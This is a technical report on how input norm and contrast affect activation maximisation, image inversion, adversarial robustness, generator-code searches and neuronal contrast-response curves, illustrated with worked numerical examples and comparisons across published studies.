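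Higher contrast in the examples might raise a unit's activation, but it doesn't automatically make people more accurate in these tasks. Contrast could still put synthetic images at a disadvantage. If a unit prefers B at the contrast of a visualisation but A at that of a photograph, the visualisation shows people a pattern that won't help them judge photographs. Borowski and colleagues describe matching activations but not contrast, and the main text of Zimmermann and colleagues doesn't mention matching either, so we can't tell from these results whether this explanation is right.

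Geirhos and colleagues found what they call very preliminary evidence that simpler units are easier for people to interpret. They started searches from strongly activating photographs and measured how much the gradient turned from one step to the next. A linear filter's gradient never turns, and its preferred pattern doesn't depend on the norm. Across 84 units, those whose gradients turned less in the first few steps were easier to interpret (rank correlation −0.36), but the correlation weakened when they included later steps.

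Photographs and optimised images sometimes agree about what a unit prefers. *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning* (2011) shows the 48 test images that most activated one unit, along with an image optimised at a norm of 1. Both suggest that the unit prefers faces. When the images differ in norm, such agreement also suggests that the unit's preference doesn't depend much on input scale.

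### Why activations are hard to compare

A synthetic image that activates a unit five times as strongly as any photograph may just contain the same pattern at higher contrast. Pattern B's activation rises fivefold, from 3 to 15, when its norm r increases from 3 to 7. Valid pixel values may allow this 2.3-fold increase in norm.

*Gradient-free activation maximization for identifying effective stimuli* (2019) describes a search that produced a synthetic image with a score of 72.42 for one class in CaffeNet, a variant of AlexNet. The best of 1.4 million ImageNet photographs scored 40.55. In the paper's terms, the ratio of these scores, 1.79, is the synthetic image's "relative activation", and images with a ratio above 1 are "super stimuli". If the score were proportional to input scale, increasing the best photograph's input scale by 79% would give it the same score as the synthetic image.

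Ratios of class scores have another weakness. Adding 100 to every class score would reduce the ratio from 1.79 to 1.23 but leave the network's probabilities unchanged, because the softmax function depends only on differences between scores.

Hidden units don't have a fixed scale either. If you multiply a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by ten and divide its outgoing weights by ten, the network's predictions stay the same, but the unit's activations become ten times as large. You therefore can't tell which of two units or layers responds more strongly by comparing their raw activations. Scaling exponents don't change, because the gradient and the activation both grow tenfold.

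This matters for methods that combine activations from several units. *DORA* (Bykov, Deb and colleagues, 2022) compares two units by how strongly each responds to the images that most activate the other. Suppose each unit gives 10 for its own images and 2 for the other's. The vectors compared are then (10, 2) and (2, 10), which have a cosine similarity of 0.38. If the second unit's activations were ten times as large, the vectors would be (10, 20) and (2, 100), with a similarity of 0.90, even though each unit would still respond five times as strongly to its own images as to the other's.

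With photographs, Bykov and colleagues avoid this problem by rescaling each unit's activations to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 over a dataset. Their method for synthetic images has to work without a dataset, so it uses raw activations. They acknowledge this limitation but report that the angles are usually similar to those from photographs.

One search method can also reach higher activations than another because its images have a larger norm, even if their patterns are no better. Linse and colleagues propose ProxyGrad, which computes gradients as if each ReLU let through a fraction of its negative values. After 500 steps without blur or rotation, its images produced an average activation of about 330, compared with 300 for ordinary gradients. Both methods took steps of the same length, but their images can still differ in norm, because a search that keeps going in one direction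 ends up much further from its starting point than one that keeps turning. Linse and colleagues conclude that ProxyGrad's gradients have a more stable direction, which could by itself give its images a larger norm. Rescaling both sets of images to the same norm would show whether ProxyGrad also finds better patterns.

The same uncertainty affects comparisons by eye. Zhu and Cangelosi describe the visualisations from ResNet50V2 as high-contrast and sharply divided, and suggest that its residual connections contribute to this. But they do not normalise the gradient in their searches or state a limit on input size, so a network with larger gradients would produce a stronger image in the same number of steps, whatever its architecture.

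### A procedure for fairer comparisons

The following procedure is based on this report's derivations rather than a published protocol. Its last step has precedents in relative activation and in Mahendran and Vedaldi's division by a unit's largest response to ImageNet images, but neither includes the norm matching described here.

1. **Match the mean and the norm.** Shift each preprocessed image so that every colour channel averages zero, then scale the image to norm r. Do the same after every step of a search. If a unit responds to only part of the image, compute the averages and the norm over that part. Units that respond to plain colour need a separate test, because this step removes it.

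2. **Repeat the search at several norms.** A range from a quarter to twice the norm of a typical photograph would be a reasonable start, with several random starting images at each norm. Then rescale every image found to all the other norms and measure its activation. If the same pattern wins throughout, the unit's preferred image doesn't depend on the limit within that range. If the scaling curves cross, report the winner on each side.

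3. **Report the scaling exponent of the best image.** At the best image for a given norm, small changes in the pattern have almost no effect on the activation. So if the exponent is e, allowing 1% more norm raises the highest possible activation by about e per cent, even if the best pattern changes slightly. The exponent gives no warning of an abrupt switch, however. In the two-pattern example it is 1 just below r = 3 and 3 just above.

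4. **Divide by the largest response to photographs at the same norm.** Rescale all the photographs before choosing the largest response, because a different photograph may win at each norm. For a class score, first subtract the average of all the class scores, which removes any constant they share.

Suppose the strongest photograph contains B at a norm of 3 and the synthetic image contains B at a norm of 7. The synthetic image's raw activation is 5 times the photograph's, but at the same norm the two activations are equal, because the images differ only in contrast.

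The last step depends on how well the collection of photographs covers what the unit detects. Bykov and colleagues describe a unit in CLIP, a model trained on images with captions, that appears to respond to Star Wars. ImageNet lacks such pictures, so the photographs in it that activate the unit most don't show what the unit detects. Dividing by their activations would make a synthetic image seem exceptional only because the dataset has no suitable example. Matching norms also doesn't correct for repetition, so a study that averages over positions should also report the activation at the strongest single position. At high norms, many rescaled photographs will have pixel values outside the valid range.

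### The case for stronger inputs

Keeping every search at the strength of a photograph can hide how a unit responds to stronger inputs. Someone checking the ResNet-50 that Geirhos and colleagues modified might see only normal visualisations at low norms, because the extra filters would be inactive. Stronger inputs could activate those filters and reveal that the layer contains something unusual. Stronger inputs can also show whether a unit's response levels off or starts to fall.

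In a ReLU network without per-image normalisation, a search over inputs with very large norms usually approaches the pattern that would activate the unit most strongly if the network had no biases. That pattern is a natural reference point because it doesn't depend on an arbitrary choice of norm, but it may have little relevance to photographs.

The purpose of a visualisation should therefore determine its limit. An image meant to explain how a unit responds to photographs should have a photograph's norm. A search for hidden thresholds should go well beyond that norm, and the resulting image should be published with its norm so that readers don't mistake it for the image that most activates the unit at an ordinary norm. Geirhos and colleagues likewise recommend using feature visualisations to explore a network but not to confirm a hypothesis about it, and always alongside other methods such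 as dataset examples.

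## How do other methods that optimise inputs deal with scale?

Activation maximisation raises one unit's activation as far as some limit allows. Other methods have different goals, such as reproducing a whole layer's activations, changing a classifier's decision with the smallest edit, or finding pictures that excite neurons in an animal's brain. Some of these also need an outside limit on input scale, but in others the network's output determines the scale.

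### Reconstructing an image from a layer's activations

Inversion starts from the activations Φ₀ that a layer produced for an image x₀ and looks for an image x that produces them again. The program minimises

‖Φ(x) − Φ₀‖² + R(x)

where Φ(x) is the layer's vector of activations for x, and R(x) is a penalty that favours plausible images.

In a bias-free ReLU network, the activations determine the scale. Suppose the search has found the right pattern at the wrong strength, so x = sx₀. The layer then gives sΦ₀, and the error is (s − 1)²‖Φ₀‖², which is zero only at s = 1. A penalty of λ‖x‖² makes the result somewhat too faint, because the minimum moves to

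s = ‖Φ₀‖²/(‖Φ₀‖² + λ‖x₀‖²)

With activations of norm 100, an image of norm 388 and λ = 0.01, s is 0.87, so the reconstruction has 13% less contrast than the original. Lowering the original's contrast multiplies every term in the fraction by the same factor, so the reconstruction still has 13% less contrast than the original.

After a scale-invariant layer, every scaled copy sx₀ fits the activations perfectly, so only the penalty, the bounds on pixel values and the starting image determine the contrast of the reconstruction. Mahendran and Vedaldi bounded their pixel values partly because they expected this problem.

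Biases before a normalisation layer preserve some information about scale, but only for inputs that aren't too strong. In the three-channel layer discussed earlier, the only channel active above s = 2 has an activation of 1.37 at s = 4 and 1.41 at s = 10. If the recorded activation can be off by up to 0.01 in either direction, a value of 1.37 means s is between 3.6 and 4.5, but a value of 1.41 is compatible with any s from about 6 upwards.

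AlexNet's local response normalisation causes a different difficulty, because its output rises and then falls as the input gets stronger. With the constants given earlier, five activities with a norm of 110 produce almost the same output as they do when scaled up to a norm of 400. An inversion program could return either strength with almost no error, and which one it returned would probably depend on its starting image.

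### Adversarial perturbations and dim images

An adversarial perturbation is a small change δ that makes a classifier choose a different class. Let D(x) be the size of the smallest one for an image x. In a bias-free network, scaling an image never changes its class, which leads to a short proof:

If x + δ and x have different classes, so do s(x + δ) = sx + sδ and sx.

Hence D(sx) = s D(x).

(The first line shows that D(sx) is at most s D(x). Scaling back by 1/s shows that it can't be smaller.) The decision stays the same at every strength, but the distance to the nearest decision boundary is proportional to the strength. If an image of norm 388 is 2 away from the boundary, the same image at a quarter of its strength is 0.5 away. A perturbation of size 1 can therefore change the decision for the weaker image but not for the original.

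The proof requires only that scaling leaves the decision unchanged, so it also covers networks that normalise each image straight after a bias-free first layer. It holds for any measure of size that doubles when the perturbation doubles, including the largest change to any single pixel. If an attacker may change each raw pixel value by up to 8/255 (about 0.031), the largest change is 3% of the range in a photograph whose values run from 0 to 1. At 10% contrast, the values run from 0.45 to 0.55, and the same change is 31% of the range.

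Biases break the proportionality. Within one linear region, the difference between two class scores is v·x + d, where d is now the effective bias of the difference. For the scaled image, the distance to the point where the two scores tie is

(s v·x + d)/‖v‖

If ‖v‖ = 1, v·x = 4 and d = 6, the distance is 10 at full strength, and halving the image reduces it only to 8. These proportions resemble those typical of Etmann and colleagues' least robust ImageNet network. In their most robust network, almost the whole difference scaled with the image, so a distance of 10 would fall to about 5. A robust network could therefore lose a larger share of its safety margin when an image is dimmed. This is only a rough guide, because dimming a real photograph usually moves it through many linear regions.

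With a negative d, the distance falls even faster. If v·x is 12 and d is −2, the distance drops from 10 at full strength to 4 at half strength and reaches zero at s = 1/6, where the decision changes without any perturbation. The decision must change at some scale whenever the network assigns the zero point to a different class from the photograph.

The bias-free ResNet-50 trained by Geng and colleagues would allow an exact test. An attack with budget ε on full-strength images should succeed as often as one with budget 0.1ε on images at s = 0.1, apart from rounding and limits on pixel values. If the budget stays at ε, accuracy under attack should be lower for the dim images, even though accuracy without an attack doesn't change. Anyone comparing robustness across images of different contrast should therefore also report the budget as a fraction of each image's norm.

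### Searching the codes of an image generator

A program can search the inputs of an image generator, a network that turns a list of numbers, called a code, into a picture. *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (2016) looks for the code whose picture most activates a chosen unit. Its generators were trained to reconstruct images from the activations of one layer of CaffeNet, an AlexNet variant, so they are a learned form of inversion. Each number in the code stands for one CaffeNet unit, and the program keeps it between zero and three standard deviations of that unit's activation on ordinary images. These bounds loosely limit the code's norm, as pixel bounds do for an image, and they substantially improved the pictures. The paper also reports no correlation between how strongly a picture activates a unit and how recognisable it is.

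Neuroscientists adopted the method because they can't compute gradients through a brain and need a search that uses only the responses to the pictures shown. Wang and Ponce (2022), in *High-performance Evolutionary Algorithms for Online Neuron Control*, compared such searches on units in AlexNet and ResNet-50, then on neurons in two macaque monkeys. Their generator, DeePSim, turns a code of 4,096 numbers into a picture. The most successful family of algorithms, CMA, draws a group of random codes around a central one, ranks them by the response to their pictures, and moves the centre towards the best. A simulated run had 75 rounds of 40 pictures.

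Multiplying a DeePSim code by a constant mainly changes the picture's contrast, so the norm of the code acts as the input scale. In the simulated runs, the squared norm of the central code grew almost perfectly in proportion to the number of rounds. The final norm averaged 395 for searches driven by AlexNet units and 391 for searches driven by pure noise, so the units had little effect on this growth. In 4,096 dimensions, a random step is nearly at right angles to the current code, so it lengthens the code whatever the unit responds to. Some of the rise in activation during such a search may therefore come from contrast that the search would have added anyway.

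As the norm of the code grows, a step of the same length turns it through a smaller angle, and the pictures in one round become more alike. From the first round to the last, the typical angle between two codes in the same round fell from 90 to 29 degrees. The spread of the codes in each dimension fell much less, from 3.0 to 2.31, and stopped shrinking after about 25 rounds. These figures are consistent, since two random codes with a norm of 395 and a spread of 2.31 in each of 4,096 dimensions should be about 29 degrees apart. Wang and Ponce found that the visible differences between pictures followed the angle, not the straight-line distance. Scale-invariant units slow down gradient ascent in the same way, but here the smaller turns helped the search settle on a good picture.

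### Why Wang and Ponce searched on a sphere

Wang and Ponce then designed SphereCMA, which keeps every code at a norm of 300, so the codes lie on a sphere. It chooses new codes at a set angle from the current centre of the search. It reduces this angle on a fixed schedule, because the norm can no longer grow and make the angle smaller. They chose this design partly because angles match visible differences better, and partly because generators often learn from codes drawn from a normal distribution, nearly all of which have about the same length in many dimensions.

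The second reason supports using a sphere, but not a radius of 300. With 4,096 dimensions and a standard deviation of 1, a vector's typical length is √4,096, or 64. They chose 300 because successful searches had ended at similar norms and because high-contrast pictures usually produce stronger responses in neurons and network units. The radius sets the contrast, and they wanted strong responses from the start.

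The table shows the results for AlexNet without simulated noise. Each score is a fraction of the highest noise-free activation that any compared algorithm reached for the same unit, averaged over ten units per layer. The middle column shows results for the CMA variant also used on monkeys.

| AlexNet layer | Genetic algorithm | CMA variant, norm free to grow | SphereCMA, norm 300 | Gain from the sphere |
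|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv2 | 0.53 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 8% |
| conv3 | 0.44 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 12% |
| conv4 | 0.38 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 13% |
| conv5 | 0.37 | 0.76 | 0.91 | 21% |
| fc6 | 0.24 | 0.57 | 0.77 | 34% |
| fc7 | 0.32 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 25% |
| fc8 (class scores) | 0.31 | 0.70 | 0.87 | 23% |

SphereCMA outperformed the free search with shorter codes than the free search had at the end, so higher final contrast is unlikely to explain its lead. It did have an advantage earlier, because the free search started from a code of zeros and, at its average rate of growth, would reach a norm of 300 only after about 43 of the 75 rounds. SphereCMA's lead disappeared when the simulated responses included heavy noise.

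The gains are larger in the fully connected layers (fc6 to fc8) than in the convolutional ones. Wang and Ponce also found that deeper units respond to changes in many more directions of the code. This makes their best pictures harder to find and gives a better algorithm more room to improve, which could explain the larger gains. Another possible explanation is that deep units depend less on contrast and more on pattern. Wang and Ponce don't plot activation against code norm for each layer, and without such a plot the scores can't be converted into scaling exponents. It would be easy to make by multiplying the final code from each search by a range of factors and recording the activation.

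A fixed norm is also useful for studying level sets, the collections of images that produce the same response in a unit. Wang and Ponce (2022) examine these in *On the Level Sets and Invariance of Neural Tuning Landscapes*. If a unit is positively homogeneous, any image that activates it can be rescaled to produce a given activation, so an unrestricted level set would contain every pattern the unit responds to, each at a different contrast. In recordings from monkeys, Wang and Ponce kept the code norm fixed and varied only the code's direction, so their 90 response maps compare images at roughly one contrast. Sharp, isolated peaks were more common in higher visual areas, and units in deeper network layers showed a similar trend. The maps can't show whether the peaks would stay in the same place at another contrast.

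Unlike in DeePSim, scaling the code in BigGAN and StyleGAN also changes the content of the picture, and Wang and Ponce recommend exploring different norms for these generators instead of fixing one. A search that leaves the norm free has its own bias, because the code's random growth favours whatever pictures the generator makes from long codes.

Contrast also needs to be matched when comparing two generators. In *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, Wang and Ponce (2026) ran searches with DeePSim, whose pictures look like textures, and BigGAN, whose pictures look like photographs of objects. DeePSim produced higher activations in every network layer they tested. In monkeys, DeePSim succeeded in all ten experiments in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, while BigGAN succeeded in none. In the posterior inferotemporal cortex, a much later visual area,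 the two succeeded about equally often (67 and 65 of 106 experiments). Wang and Ponce interpret this change between areas as a shift from texture towards object features. But the two sets of pictures also differ on many low-level measures, so repeating the comparison at matched contrast would show whether contrast contributes to the difference in V1.

### How a neuron responds to contrast

Neurons have a maximum firing rate, so their responses to contrast must level off. A standard description, often called the Naka-Rushton function, is

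R = cⁿ/(cⁿ + c₅₀ⁿ)

where R is the response as a fraction of its ceiling, c the contrast, n a number that sets the steepness, and c₅₀ the contrast that produces half the ceiling. Differentiating on log-log axes gives the scaling exponent:

e = n(1 − R)

The exponent is close to n for very faint pictures, equals n/2 at c₅₀ and approaches 0 as the response nears its maximum. The table shows two invented neurons.

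| Contrast | R, with c₅₀ = 20%, n = 2 | Exponent | R, with c₅₀ = 10%, n = 2.5 | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.06 | 1.88 | 0.15 | 2.12 |
| 10% | 0.20 | 1.60 | 0.50 | 1.25 |
| 20% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.38 |
| 40% | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.97 | 0.08 |
| 100% | 0.96 | 0.08 | 1.00 | 0.01 |

Many neurons also fire when the screen is blank, much as a network's biases can activate a unit at the zero point. De Franceschi and Solomon (2018), in *Visual response properties of neurons in the superficial layers*, fitted a modified version of the function to cells in the mouse superior colliculus, a visual area in the midbrain. They generally describe a response as the change from the firing rate during a blank grey screen. Subtracting the response to the zero point would also help in networks. For the unit a = 1 + s, it raises the exponent at s = 1 from 0.5 to 1.

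The usual explanation for the levelling off is divisive normalisation, in which a neuron's response is divided by the combined activity of its neighbours. In a simple version, picture p at contrast c drives neuron i with strength cwᵢ, and

Rᵢ = (cwᵢ)ⁿ/(σⁿ + Σ(cwⱼ)ⁿ)

The sum runs over the neuron and its neighbours, and σ is a constant that prevents division by zero. Dividing top and bottom by Σwⱼⁿ turns this into the Naka-Rushton function with a ceiling of wᵢⁿ/Σwⱼⁿ and

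c₅₀ = σ/(Σwⱼⁿ)^(1/n)

The numerator and denominator grow with the same power of contrast, so the response levels off, whereas in AlexNet's local response normalisation it falls.

Both the ceiling and c₅₀ depend on the picture, because different pictures drive the neighbours differently. A neuron's preferred picture can therefore change with contrast. For example, suppose n = 2 and σ = 1. Picture A drives the neuron with strength 3 but also excites its neighbours, for a total sum of squares of 36. Picture B drives it with strength 2 and hardly excites the neighbours, for a total of 5.

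| Contrast | Response to A | Response to B |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| 22% | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 50% | 0.23 | 0.44 |
| 100% | 0.24 | 0.67 |

The best faint picture is the one that drives the neuron most, but for strong pictures what matters is how much the neuron is driven relative to its neighbours.

### Fixing the contrast of images made for neurons

Some searches use a network that stands in for the neuron. Researchers record a neuron's responses to many pictures, fit a model that predicts them, and then optimise a picture on the model. Wang and Ponce did this in 2026 to bring out the features that each recording site preferred. Such a search can fix a picture's average brightness and contrast by making this adjustment after each step:

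x ← m + κ(x − x̄)/sd(x)

Here x̄ is the picture's average pixel value, sd(x) its standard deviation, m the chosen brightness and κ the chosen contrast. For N pixels, the adjusted picture is always κ√N away from a uniform grey of value m. The rule is therefore the fixed-norm limit used by Erhan and colleagues with m as the zero point, plus the condition that the average doesn't change. (Clipping pixels to the range of the screen afterwards would alter both quantities slightly.)

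A limit is especially important when searching with a model, because the model's response can differ from the neuron's at high contrast. The response of a ReLU network without per-image normalisation often keeps rising, while the neuron's levels off. An unlimited search would therefore return a very high-contrast picture with a predicted response that the neuron could never produce. Keeping κ within the range of the recorded pictures restricts the search to the region where the data constrain the model.

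The contrast of the other pictures shown also affects the response. In *Contrast gain control is a reparameterization of a population response curve*, Tring, Moosavi and colleagues (2024) showed mice rapid sequences of striped patterns and recorded groups of V1 neurons. All the sequences used the same seven contrasts, from 5% to 100%, but in different proportions, so that the average contrast was 11%, 22% or 46%. If r(c) is the list of all the neurons' responses to a pattern at contrast c, then the responses at each average contrast were close to r(gc), where the factor g falls as the average contrast rises. So after a run of high-contrast patterns, the neurons respond as if the current pattern had lower contrast.

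Scaling the responses down would give g r(c) and leave the direction of the response vector unchanged. With r(gc), the vector moves along the same curve that it follows when contrast changes, and this curve can bend, so the vector's direction can change. A convolutional network has no such memory at test time, since its response to a picture doesn't depend on earlier inputs.

If monkey neurons adapt as the mouse neurons did, a search whose code norm grows with every round would gradually lower their sensitivity, and the same picture would score lower late in the search than early on. Wang and Ponce mixed the pictures from their two searches at random, so the average contrast at any moment was the same for both. This makes the comparison between searches fairer, but it doesn't remove the drift in sensitivity.

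### Later visual areas and deeper layers

V2, the next area after V1 in the brain, reaches half its maximum response at a lower contrast than V1 does. *Hierarchical neural circuit theory of normalization and inter-areal communication* (Pal, Rawat and colleagues, 2026) presents a model of the two areas in which each normalises its own activity and V2 sends signals back to V1. In the model, V2 has a lower c₅₀ and a steeper curve than V1. Earlier recordings from the two areas show the same differences, and other studies found the same trend from the lateral geniculate nucleus, which relays signals from the eye, through V1 to the motion area MT. Pal and colleagues say they didn't adjust the model's parameters to reproduce such trends.

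Putting one normalising stage after another can produce both effects, even without feedback. Let V1 follow the first invented neuron above, with c₅₀ = 20% and n = 2, and let V2 apply the same kind of function to V1's response R₁:

R₂ = R₁²/(R₁² + k²)

At low contrast, the exponents of the two stages multiply to give 4, so V2's curve is steeper than V1's. Whether V2 also levels off earlier depends on how strongly V1 drives it. V1 reaches half its ceiling at a contrast of 20%, while V2 reaches half its own at 12% with k = 0.3 and at 30% with k = 3.

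The trend resembles the flattening that Sundararajan and colleagues saw in a deep layer of GoogLeNet, but that doesn't show a shared cause. VGG-19's class scores level off because of its biases, whereas the model of V1 and V2 depends on division by neighbouring activity. For very strong inputs, a normalised neuron stays near its maximum response, but a plateau in a ReLU network without per-image normalisation usually ends. The evidence is also uneven, because physiologists have measured contrast curves for single neurons in several areas, while the network results mostly describe whole layers or class scores.
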